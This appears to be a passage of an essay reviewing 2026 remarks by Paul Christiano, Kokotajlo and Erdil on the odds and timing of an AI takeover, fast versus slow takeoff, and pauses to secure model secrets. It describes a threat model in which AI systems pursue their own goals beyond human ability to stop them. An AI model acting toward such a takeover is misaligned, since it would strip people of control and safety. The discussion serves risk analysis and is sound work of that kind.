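Field reports that Christiano, the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him calling the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

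Christiano's most urgent worry was a fast takeoff, which he had once thought less likely, so his warning does not prove that a slow one is dangerous. In a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than 1%. He feared that AI would automate AI research and set off a rapid intelligence explosion. If superintelligence arrived next year and the world economy then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own 2018 test.

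The months before his lectures also suggest that a warning may be of little use. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, Christiano argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. He called this an "extremely alarming warning shot" for many people and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. A few weeks' notice isn't long enough for the regulators and inspectors that Hibbard wanted.

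Christiano advised the leading companies to create more time by pausing work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, someone less careful might steal a dangerous AI that a company had held back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's view that there is "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. According to Patel's introduction, Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, so he doesn't expect a pause alone to be enough.

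Eleven days after that interview, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more likely than not, while Erdil gave it about a 20% chance. Both thought even 20% was high enough that society needs a plan. They disagreed separately about how well AIs would treat people once AIs far outnumber and outthink them, and about how much to infer from the fact that present AIs mostly seem nice. Erdil's middle estimate for full automation is 2040, which would give researchers about fourteen years to work on the question of how AIs would treat people.
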